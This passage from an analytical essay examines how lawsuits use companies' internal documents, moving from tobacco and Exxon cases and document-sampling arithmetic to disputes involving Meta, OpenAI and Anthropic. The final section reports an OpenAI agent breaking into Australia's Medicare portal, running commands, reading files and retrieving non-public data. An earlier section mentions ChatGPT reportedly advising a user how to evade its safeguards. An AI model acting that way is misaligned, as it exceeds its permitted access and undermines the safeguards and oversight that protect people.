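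In October, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles bellwether trial, Meta settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi known as K.D.B. Some headlines said the settlement came "during trial", which is true only if jury selection counts as part of the trial. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that K.D.B. and a second plaintiff, a 16-year-old, continued their case against Snap.

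These early exits make the bellwether trials less informative. If companies settle the cases they most fear losing and plaintiffs drop the ones they expect to lose, the remaining verdicts don't fairly represent the roughly 2,000 lawsuits still waiting when Kaley won. Her verdict shows that a jury can find that Meta and Google knew of a danger to minors, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often other juries would agree. The next federal test case, brought by the Tucson Unified School District in Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027.

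## Cases the documents did not win, and how to test for selective quotation

Meta settled with the states before anyone decided whether the states had quoted its documents fairly. Three earlier cases, two about cigarettes and one about oil, ended in a decision, and in each the company defeated most or all of the claims. A misreading of the company's documents was the main problem with the claims only in the oil case.

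### *Cipollone v. Liggett*

Rose Cipollone started smoking as a teenager in the 1940s. She sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. Her husband, Antonio, continued the case, which Judge H. Lee Sarokin tried in Newark in 1988. Sarokin later used evidence from the trial in *Haines*.

The family's lawyers showed the jury internal papers to prove that the companies had known about the dangers of smoking before the government acted. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a 1961 Liggett report described certain ingredients of cigarettes as "cancer-causing", "cancer-promoting" and "poisonous", but also as "stimulating, pleasurable, and flavorful". In April 1988 Sarokin refused to dismiss the fraud and conspiracy claims, writing that the evidence could lead jurors to find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose,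 and devastating in its results".

The law review article *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* reports that on 13 June 1988 the six jurors rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy against all three companies. They did find that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that its failure to do so was a cause of Cipollone's smoking and death. But they assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Cipollone, and New Jersey law barred damages for anyone more than half at fault.

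The jury still awarded her husband $400,000, the first money that any plaintiff had won from a tobacco company. Darnell and Nadler explain in *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial* that the award was for breach of an express warranty, meaning a promise that Liggett had made to consumers about its cigarettes. The encyclopedia entry gives the impression that it was for failure to warn. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial in 1990 because Sarokin had not let Liggett try to show that Cipollone disbelieved its advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed some of the claims to continue in 1992, but the family dropped the case later that year.

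Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure why the papers failed to prove fraud, but the dates were one difficulty. A federal law requiring warnings on cigarette packs took effect on 1 January 1966, and the trial court had barred claims based on the companies' advertising and public relations after that day, according to the LSU Law Center's *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*. The 1961 report could help with only the last five years of the period that counted, and it could not show what Liggett knew when Cipollone began to smoke.

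The fraud claim more likely failed because reliance was not proven. A private plaintiff suing for fraud must normally show that she acted on the false statement, which the government did not have to show in its racketeering case. The jurors thought Cipollone was 80 percent responsible for her own death, so they probably also thought she had smoked for her own reasons. The failure-to-warn claim they accepted against Liggett did not depend on a false statement.

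Tobacco companies understood how much the "free choice" defense mattered. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) quotes an internal Tobacco Institute memo that called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". According to the memo, the industry could not defend smoking as "free choice" if the smoker was addicted.

### *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*

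Alfred McTear, a Scottish smoker, died of lung cancer at 48. His widow, Margaret, sued Imperial Tobacco, alleging that he had smoked its cigarettes from 1964 to 1992 and that the company had been negligent in selling them, or at least in selling them without proper warnings. Lord Nimmo Smith rejected her claim in the Court of Session on 31 May 2005 (*McTear v Imperial Tobacco Ltd*).

The Irish Examiner's *Link to smoker's death 'was not proved'* lists what she had to prove:

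1. Cigarette smoking can cause lung cancer.
2. It caused Alfred McTear's lung cancer.
3. He smoked enough of Imperial's cigarettes for them to have caused it.
4. He smoked them because Imperial had breached a duty of care toward him, and that breach caused or contributed to the cancer.

She failed to prove even that smoking can cause lung cancer, which is startling for a case decided in 2005. Richard Doll, whose 1950 study with Austin Bradford Hill had helped to establish the link, gave evidence for her at the age of 91. He told the Court of Session that an international working group he chaired had agreed unanimously in 1986 that smoking was the major cause of lung cancer. The group had 27 members. But her lawyers had not put the original studies in evidence, and the judge held that he could not simply adopt the experts' conclusion. *Smoking case fails*, by the law firm Thompsons, explains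 that the experts had to teach him enough epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, to reach his own. The case had been refused legal aid, and her experts had all worked without a fee.

The judge in *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Ltd* wrote that he was "unable to find it proved that cigarette smoking can cause lung cancer", in a passage reproduced in Comparative Law Blog's *Court in UK Rejects Tobacco Claim in Landmark Case* (2005). He was ruling on the evidence in one trial and did not find that cigarettes are harmless. Tobacco Control Laws' *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Ltd* overstates the ruling when it reports that the court held there was no causal connection between smoking and disease.

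More documents would have been less likely to change his ruling on the second step. Doll and Hill had found that heavy smokers were 24 times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer. If that difference is due to smoking, 23 of every 24 such deaths among heavy smokers, or about 96 percent, would not have happened without it. That is far above the usual civil standard of proof, but Nimmo Smith called it a fallacy to apply a statistical probability to one person. Charles Platz, a pathologist who gave evidence against the claim, had examined a slide of McTear's tumor and said it could not show the cause, because this kind of cancer looks the same in smokers and non-smokers. Taken literally, the ruling means that hardly any smoker could prove causation, however large the risk.

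Imperial's knowledge mattered in the case because the widow would not have needed to prove that smoking causes lung cancer if the company had admitted it. The company had not, and its chief executive denied the link in court in 2003. The judge found "no direct evidence" that Imperial had ever accepted a connection between smoking and disease, and he declined to infer that it had. The year after his ruling, Judge Kessler had far more evidence when she decided what the American companies knew.

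Internal documents proving that Imperial knew of the danger would probably not have saved the claim, because the judge held that a manufacturer owes no duty of care to a smoker who already knows the risks. He found that the British public knew by 1964 that smoking might cause lung cancer, and that McTear knew it before 1971, the first year for which there was acceptable evidence that he smoked Imperial's John Player brand. The judge accepted that McTear could be called addicted in the sense that he found it hard to stop, but not that he was unable to.

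Imperial disputed the danger but also relied on its customer's awareness of it, much as Reynolds had done with addiction. A company that has spent years disputing publicity about a risk cannot easily blame a customer for not believing that publicity.

### New York's suit against ExxonMobil

In 2015 InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times reported that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming decades earlier, while the company publicly questioned it. New York's attorney general opened an investigation that year. When the state sued in October 2018, its main accusation had shifted from climate science to what ExxonMobil had told investors about future climate policy.

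The company had said it used a "proxy cost" of carbon in its planning, an assumed price on each ton of emissions that stood in for taxes and regulations governments might introduce. The state's lawyers found lower figures in internal planning papers and argued that the company was using one price in public and another in private.

Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case in Manhattan without a jury and rejected it on 10 December 2019 (*People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*). He found that the two sets of figures measured different things. Exxon used the proxy cost to forecast how climate policies would affect worldwide demand for oil and gas. The lower figures were what Exxon expected to pay for emissions from particular projects. A company could honestly assume that an average price of $60 a ton would reduce demand for gasoline and still budget $20 a ton for a refinery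 in a place that charges $20.

New York lost this case even though the legal standard was not demanding. Under the Martin Act, the state's securities-fraud law, the attorney general does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on its statements. The state dropped its two other fraud claims at the end of the trial. Ostrager held that the state had not even shown that the company's statements would have misled a reasonable investor, and he noted that it had called no investor who claimed to have been misled.

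The state had treated two real figures as conflicting measures of the same thing. This mistake is easy to make with internal papers, because employees don't define terms their colleagues already know. The best way to avoid it is to ask someone who used the figures at the time, and Ostrager heard testimony from such people.

He described the suit as "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so he did not decide the question that the reporters had raised in 2015.

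### Counting ExxonMobil's documents

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, had tried to answer that question two years before the trial, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They were taking up an invitation from ExxonMobil, which had accused the reporters of cherry-picking, published some of the papers and told the public, "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind."

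"Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)", published in 2017, examined 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles that ran in the *New York Times*. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes read each document and recorded whether it acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people, expressed doubt, did both, or took no position. They also coded what the documents conveyed about whether climate change is serious and can be solved.

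Among the documents that took a position on human-caused climate change, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal papers acknowledged it, allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

The company called the study inaccurate and its authors activists. It commissioned a critique from Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of content analysis, and in 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment in the journal that had carried the study. The critics made three main objections:

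- The documents were not a random sample.
- Supran and Oreskes had done the coding themselves, knowing what they expected to find.
- They had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although the two merged only in 1999.

The first objection is right about the internal papers. Reporters and campaigners had chosen most of those available, so the 80 percent figure is not an estimate of what ExxonMobil's files contain. But the main comparison is between published research and published advertisements, so it does not depend on the internal papers. Much of the research came from a list that ExxonMobil had drawn up to show its contribution to climate science. The list may have favored papers that acknowledged the problem, which would raise the 83 percent figure, but ExxonMobil has little reason to object to its own selection.

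The second objection is also fair, although the bias in the coding would have to be extensive to produce a gap of 71 points. Coding by outsiders who did not know the hypothesis would have been more convincing.

The third objection is the most serious. Mobil ran most of the early advertorials, while Exxon had done much of the early research. If one company's scientists accepted climate change and another company's advertisements questioned it, neither company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 with a reply and an addendum, in which they analyzed more documents. They reported that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research before the merger, that Exxon itself had publicly expressed doubts, and that the merged company continued to do so. This largely answers the objection, but the original study should have separated the companies.

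Counting documents can show that people inside a company repeatedly accepted a claim, which supplies part of the three-step inference that the D.C. Circuit drew about the cigarette executives. Even better sampling would not show who approved an advertisement or what that person believed.

### Searching an archive without finding only what one wants

Most people who work with internal documents search for them by keyword and do no quantitative analysis. In *Tobacco industry documents* (2000), Ruth Malone and Edith Balbach warned that the newly opened cigarette archives were enormous and poorly indexed, and that a document found on its own is easy to misread. Searching had become much easier by 2011, when Stacey Anderson and colleagues described the usual method in *Tobacco documents research methodology*. In this method, a researcher starts with broad terms, uses the names and dates in useful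 documents to find others, and checks the results against outside sources.

Elias and colleagues used this method to study how Philip Morris understood addiction around 2000, when it admitted that nicotine is addictive. Their first searches, for phrases such as "nicotine addiction", returned more than 40,000 results, or about 11,000 when limited to Philip Morris. They then searched for names, project titles and the reference numbers of neighboring papers until they found only documents they had already seen. Their final analysis used 153 documents.

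The company's internal papers were more complicated than someone looking for damning quotations would have expected. Its scientists were not simply saying in private what the company eventually said in public. According to a 1996 internal statement, calling nicotine addictive "may be good public health" but was doubtful as science. In 2000 the company brought together pharmacologists and psychologists, who concluded that nicotine was "not the sole determinant of smoking behavior". They gave equal weight to stress, friends, education and whether a person was starting, continuing or trying to quit. They were also interested in "chippers", people who smoke lightly for years without becoming dependent.

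After 2000, Philip Morris emphasized nicotine more in public than its own scientists did in private. Elias and colleagues consider the new position as "opportunistic" as the company's earlier denials of addiction, because a company that sells other nicotine products gains if people think of smoking as a nicotine problem. The scientists' private views do not justify those denials. A drug can be addictive even if other things also keep people smoking, and a second group of company scientists accepted in 2005 that smoking is addictive.

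The same group estimated that nicotine alone could cause dependence in between 2 and 50 percent of users. Elias and colleagues infer that nicotine was not the main cause of compulsive use in the other 50 to 98 percent. That goes further than the estimate, since people who are not dependent may not use nicotine compulsively at all. The papers may also be less candid than they look. By the late 1990s Philip Morris was fighting lawsuits over addiction, and one of the presentations that played down nicotine had circulated among its senior lawyers.

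The 153 documents cannot show how common a view was, because Elias and colleagues left out papers that repeated what they already knew. That is sensible when the aim is to reconstruct an argument, but a view that appeared in 500 memos and a view that appeared in one could each be represented by a single document. A researcher who wants to claim that "most" people in a company believed something needs to count the repetitions.

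Doll told the *McTear* court that Bradford Hill had taught him to try to disprove his own work. Before their study, Doll would have bet that car exhaust and road tar caused lung cancer. A lawyer or journalist with a striking memo can do something similar by first reading the rest of the document, then searching for papers that contradict the memo as hard as they searched for the memo itself. Doing this with Instagram's body-image slide would have turned up the eleven results that pointed the other way.

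### The chance of finding one alarming memo

Arithmetic can show how little a single quotation may prove. Suppose that one memo in 1,000 is alarmist by chance, because its author misread a table or enjoyed dramatic phrases. Each memo then has a 0.999 probability of not being alarmist. If the memos are independent, the probability that none of 5,000 is alarmist is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.7 percent. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

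1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3 percent

If one memo in 1,000 contains a frightening sentence, a lawyer who searches 5,000 memos will very likely find at least one such sentence, and will find five on average. About 700 memos are enough for an even chance of finding one. Cigarette companies produced millions of pages, so one frightening sentence somewhere in their files is no evidence that their scientists shared the fear.

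Finding many more than five would be good reason to doubt that the alarm was random. If the assumptions hold, the chance of finding fifteen or more is only about 0.02 percent.

But the assumptions often fail. Memos are not independent when the same people write them. Suppose that 50 employees wrote 100 memos each, and that one employee in 1,000 is an alarmist who fills every memo with warnings. The chance that the files contain any alarmist memo falls to about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If they do contain one, they probably contain 100, and the other 99 add little evidence to the first. A test for selective quotation should therefore count authors as well as memos, and check whether later memos were copied from an earlier one.

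The rate of one in 1,000 is also invented. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to read a sample of ordinary memos on subjects that everyone agrees posed no danger, and count how many contain a warning.

The calculation applies only to the claim that a view was common, and it does not weaken a single memo as proof of notice. If the chemist at the air-freshener company warned the vice president about coughing children, the vice president had notice, even if 4,999 other memos were about packaging.

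### What a random sample can prove

A researcher can find out whether a view was common by drawing papers at random. Suppose a company has several thousand papers discussing whether its product causes a certain harm. The researcher draws 100 of them, and 60 accept that it does.

The best estimate for the whole set is 60 percent, but another draw of 100 would give a somewhat different number. The standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 50 to 70 percent. The Wilson formula, which is slightly better, gives 50 to 69 percent. If researchers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true share.

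This estimate is much better evidence of a shared view than a page of quotations. Even at the bottom of the range, about half of the relevant papers accept that the harm exists, so the company could not plausibly dismiss those papers as one employee's opinion. If its executives had read none of them, the company would still have to answer a different question.

The researcher must define "relevant" papers without regard to whether they accept the harm. Sampling from all papers about nicotine is fair, but sampling from all papers containing the word "addictive" would probably inflate the result. Two people should also code the papers separately. If one counts 60 that accept the harm and the other counts 45, their disagreement matters more than the sampling error. The 60 percent is also a share of papers, and the share of employees who accepted the harm may be very different if a few scientists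 wrote most of the papers.

### Papers that did not survive

Random sampling fails most seriously when the company has chosen which papers survive. Suppose a company had 1,000 relevant papers, of which 750 accepted the harm, and it destroyed half of those 750. Of the 625 surviving papers, 375 would accept the harm, or 60 percent. A random sample of 100 surviving papers would typically produce an interval of 50 to 69 percent, which excludes the true figure of 75 percent.

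A larger sample makes this worse, because the result looks more precise but is just as wrong. With 10,000 papers from a bigger archive, the interval would narrow to about 59 to 61 percent.

Among surviving papers, the odds of damaging to other papers equal the original odds multiplied by the survival rate of damaging papers divided by that of the others. Here the original odds were 3 to 1 and damaging papers were half as likely to survive, so the odds among the survivors were 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent damaging. Leaks distort the odds in the opposite direction. If 300 papers out of 1,000 accept the harm, and a whistleblower copies 90 of those and 60 of the other 700, then 60 percent of the leaked papers will also accept the harm, twice the true share.

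Rolah McCabe, a smoker with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian company in a case that centered on document destruction. In 2002 a trial judge in Victoria concluded that the company had destroyed documents to deny any plaintiff a fair trial, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited*. He struck out the company's defense and gave judgment for McCabe, who was awarded $700,000. An appeal court overturned the decision later that year, so the case is a poor authority for what the company did. It still shows why a researcher should ask about a company's document policy before calculating any percentage.

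When missing papers have been listed, researchers can calculate how much they could change the result. If a company hands over 100 relevant papers, 60 of which acknowledge the harm, and withholds another 40 as privileged, the share of all 140 that acknowledge it must lie between 43 percent (60 of 140), if none of the withheld papers do, and 71 percent (100 of 140), if all of them do. The Minnesota case involved a huge number of privilege claims, so a range like this could have been very wide there. If a company has destroyed papers without keeping a list, nobody can calculate the range.

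## Disputes over AI developers' internal records

Nobody outside an AI developer can draw a random sample of its files, because the public has nothing like the depositories that Judge Kessler ordered for the cigarette companies. The disputes so far depend on a few documents, and in some disputes outsiders have only a reporter's or a plaintiff's description of the document. The type of document matters because a company can disown a draft more easily than a policy that several of its departments have approved.

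### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document that set limits for the company's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. One rule was "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to Global News, which carried the Reuters report, the rules also allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

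Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, which rules out the defense that they were one employee's view. The standards nearly meet even the test that R. J. Reynolds proposed to the FDA, under which only formally adopted statements count.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children and said that including them had been an error. That could mean that someone added the passages by mistake and the reviewers missed them, which is possible in a document that Gizmodo describes as more than 200 pages long. It could also mean that the reviewers read and approved the passages, then regretted it once Reuters asked. Only in the first case would the people who approved the standards not have known what was in them.

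The drafting history would help to show whether the wording was a slip or a deliberate choice. Comments in the margin, or an earlier version with a stricter rule, would suggest that people had thought about it. Senator Markey, who had questioned Facebook about its Instagram research, wrote to Meta urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots. He contrasted the company's supposed ban on children with the hypothetical examples that recur in the standards. The more often such examples recur, the less likely a slip is. His point about the ban is weaker, because Instagram admits users from the age of 13 and many people would call a 14-year-old a child.

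The standards show that Meta had considered the possibility of a chatbot flirting with a child and, unless the passage was a slip, decided to permit it. That would be enough for a claim that Meta had notice of the danger. The standards don't show that anyone at Meta wanted this to happen, because they defined what was allowable, which, as Gizmodo notes, need not be "ideal or even preferable".

It is much weaker evidence on the other two questions. A rule about what a chatbot may do does not show how often any chatbot did it or what happened to the children concerned. To prove deception, a plaintiff would also need a public assurance that contradicted the rule while the rule was in force. Meta's age limit is not such an assurance, because it governs only who may open an account. Markey's letter is a senator's demand, not a tribunal's finding. In an American court, the removal of the passages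 would probably not help a plaintiff much, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using a later correction to prove fault.

### OpenAI's debate about calling the police

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to OpenAI's ChatGPT. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat (Fortune, 2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, and then killed herself.

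If the report is right, a theory of collective knowledge is unnecessary here because a group of employees had discussed the same conversations and managers had made a decision about them. OpenAI clearly had notice that this user might be dangerous, but it does not follow that anyone there knew she would attack a school almost eight months later.

The outcome makes the decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. Suppose that reviewers saw 10,000 accounts in a year whose users described gun violence, and that two of those users later shot someone. If the reviewers had reported every account, 9,998 of the reports would have concerned people who never shot anyone. These figures are invented, but they show why the killings alone cannot prove that the staff misjudged the account. A better test is how the same staff treated similar accounts in the same months. If they had called the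 police about milder conversations, OpenAI would struggle to defend its decision on this one.

OpenAI's public policy is to notify the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It published that wording in a blog post in April 2026, around the time of the first lawsuits, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). That post can't have misled anyone in June 2025, so a claim of deception would have to rest on what OpenAI told the public before the shooting. It would also matter why some employees wanted to call the police. If they thought the police should hear about the user but didn't think an attack was imminent, the disagreement was about whether the threshold was too high. If managers agreed that the threat was imminent and still did not call, they broke the company's own rule.

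Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. He thereby conceded that the company should have acted differently, but his apology is little evidence of what anyone believed in June 2025.

In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed them on OpenAI for withdrawing from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province later became a plaintiff too. OPB reports that the new plaintiffs allege executives put the company's image ahead of safety. This allegation of motive could change the case considerably. A jury could find conscious disregard of other people's safety if managers thought the risk was high and kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, whereas managers who thought the risk was low made a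 judgment, possibly a bad one. A message from a manager explaining the decision would be more useful to either side than evidence that a debate took place.

OpenAI has mostly sought dismissal on grounds unrelated to what its staff knew. In September its lawyers argued that the claims belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November they argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In December they added that OpenAI does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. A judge could accept any of these arguments without rejecting any of the plaintiffs' account of the debate.

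The company has also made the familiar complaint about selective quotation, this time of the user's chats. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

These numbers are a reasonable answer to a claim that ChatGPT readily helped her, but they would be a better one if OpenAI had also given the number of violent prompts that ChatGPT did not refuse. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her how to get around its own safeguards, and one reply like that might matter more than several hundred refusals. The refusals help the plaintiffs on the question of notice, because a company could have picked out a user with 1,800 refusals for review, although a refusal by software doesn't prove that any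 employee saw it.

OpenAI also denied that updates in the fall of 2025 had made violent content easier for her to get. She had complained about those updates, so she was evidently still using ChatGPT months after OpenAI banned her account. Whether anyone at the company realized that a banned user had come back may turn out to be more important than what the dozen employees knew in June.

The judge refused to keep all the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The ruling is about access, but it will let outsiders check both sides' quotations against the full text. By early December, no court had decided whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police or had breached one.

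### The testing of GPT-4o

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Time that the company had tested the model for a week instead of months.

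Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a separate lawsuit, repeats the allegation about the week and also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team. It quotes an unnamed employee who said that colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

That remark is an anonymous person's summary. The testing record would be much better evidence, meaning the original plan, the list of tests that staff completed and the approval to launch. Without it, the length of the testing proves little. Suppose a team planned twenty tests over ten weeks but got only one week. If it borrowed enough staff and computers to finish all twenty, it may have lost almost nothing. If it finished only eight, the parents' lawyers would want to know whether the twelve it dropped included one on long conversations with suicidal teenagers. Dropping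 a test about chemical weapons might be a serious lapse, but it would have nothing to do with Adam's death.

A company that cuts its tests short is also less likely to know what its product does. The allegation that OpenAI hurried its testing therefore supports a charge of reckless disregard, as the air-freshener company's missing larger test did, better than a charge that OpenAI knew of the danger and hid it.

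This may be one reason the family's lawyers changed their case. *News Alert* (2025), a press sheet on the amended complaint, announced a move "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct" in October 2025. The new theory depended on OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. A version from July 2022 required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. Before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed this to "The assistant should not change or quit the conversation", and added that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers allege that OpenAI removed suicide safeguards twice, both times to increase engagement.

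The guidelines are good evidence of what OpenAI decided but poor evidence of its motive. A company that wants people to use its product more benefits from keeping them in conversation. But someone who confides suicidal thoughts and receives "I can't answer that" may feel dismissed, and a crisis-line volunteer would not hang up either. Edelson called the two instructions contradictory. I think that goes too far, because a trained volunteer can follow both. Still, it is fair to ask whether a language model could follow both over several months, and whether OpenAI had tested that before the launch. The company's messages about the change might reveal its motive, and the testing record might answer the other two questions.

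OpenAI had also published the 2024 guidance, in a document called the Model Spec, a few days before it released GPT-4o. Because the guidance was public, the family can use it to show that OpenAI made a deliberate choice, but can hardly use it to show that OpenAI hid that choice.

The lawyers in the *Lines* case put events in the wrong order. They write that OpenAI's own researchers warned of safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", that Altman promised to do more, and that the company then rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days before Jan Leike, who had just left his job leading the company's work on controlling advanced AI, posted that warning. Altman's promise may have been hollow, but the launch can't have broken it. The lawyers also quote former executives who accused Altman of lying in general. American courts usually exclude evidence of bad character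 when a party offers it to show how someone behaved on a particular occasion, and these accusations would not prove that any one statement about testing was false.

The *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that Adam's decline followed a pattern that "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped". The tobacco cases never had to address whether a company knows something that only its software has detected. If software scored Adam's messages for risk and no employee looked at the scores, then nobody at OpenAI knew even part of the story, and even a theory of collective knowledge would have no employees' knowledge to combine. The family could still argue that a company which builds a detector and assigns nobody to read its results has chosen not to know. That argument would not work for Tumbler Ridge, where employees did read the messages.

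OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither argument concerns how long the company tested GPT-4o or what it left out. The claims about testing are allegations from the plaintiffs' side, which it would have to prove in court.

### The leaked draft about Mythos

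In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, left a draft blog post about an unreleased model in a publicly searchable data store. Fortune (2026) reviewed the material and asked the company about it. In the draft, Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos and reported that it got "dramatically higher scores on tests" than any earlier Anthropic model.

The draft announcement was not strictly an internal research document, because its writers meant to publish some version of it. It also leans toward favorable results, which people writing a product announcement have every reason to highlight, whereas the researchers who made Facebook's slides about teenagers highlighted the worst results. Without the scores, a claim of high performance in such a draft is weak evidence of what a model can do.

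Anthropic called the documents "early drafts of content that were being considered for publication". This is the standard reply about drafts, and the documents partly support it. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports two versions of the post, identical except for the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The company had clearly not settled on a name, but the lack of other changes suggests that the rest of the text was fairly stable. Nobody has identified the writer or shown that a senior person had approved either version.

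Anthropic had not disclosed the model's existence before the leak, but silence about an unreleased product does not normally mislead anyone. When Fortune asked, a spokesperson called the model "a step change" and the most capable Anthropic had built, and said some customers were already trying it. In April the company announced it as Mythos and at first gave access only to selected organizations, so they could use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's private and public statements agree closely on the main point, the model's power.

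A draft like this would be important evidence if it had differed from the published announcement, for example by including a warning that the announcement left out. Even then, the deletion would need explaining, because later tests might have shown that the warning was wrong, or somebody might have thought it would frighten customers.

The way the papers got out also affects their value as evidence. No whistleblower inside Anthropic picked them to make a case against the company, though reporters still decided which sentences to quote.

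### When OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The dispute is about timing, since nobody denies that this happened and OpenAI has apologized.

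On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, sets out the dates:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | at least 29 days |
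| From the email to the agency's first look at it | almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of the breach | 9 days |

The whole delay before the email was 83 days. *Expressed my disappointment* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, included the summary that OpenAI had "waited nearly three months to disclose the breach". A company can wait, in this sense, only if it knows it has something to disclose. The dates show that OpenAI's security team knew for at least 29 days, but not that anyone at the company knew in June or July.

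OpenAI discovered the breach no later than 12 August, but a July message about it between two engineers would make that date earlier. Such a message would be in OpenAI's files, whereas the Australian papers are mostly the government's own correspondence. The security team found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of when the company became aware with an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that incident had already warned OpenAI that its agents might break into other organizations' systems, the company had notice of the general danger before it knew about the Medicare breach, and it is fair to ask how quickly it started searching.

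Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed contacting the affected organizations because it wanted "to understand more of the facts", and conceded that it should have told them much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). His explanation shows that the company knew about the problem during the second period, since it was holding back the warning to learn more about it. This is a believable reason for a delay of a few days, but much less so for a month, because the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

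The email was fairly candid. OpenAI's staff wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of its internal files and had created a small test file. They also wrote that they had found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. But they called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address for public tip-offs, where it went unnoticed for a day. That is poor evidence of an attempt to deceive, because a company that wanted to hide the breach could have sent nothing. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach.

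It is harder to say what OpenAI ought to have known in the first 54 days. The record of the agent's run presumably existed from 19 June, but an agent is not an employee, and a company does not know, in the ordinary sense, what is in a log that nobody has opened. One useful test, which Mihailis Diamantis proposed for scattered knowledge, is what a system for making the connection would have cost and whether the company's peers had one. OpenAI has supplied some of the information needed for this test. By October it had notified more than 100 organizations around the world and was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year, to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. That is the cost of reviewing a large backlog, and checking each run as it finished might have been cheaper.

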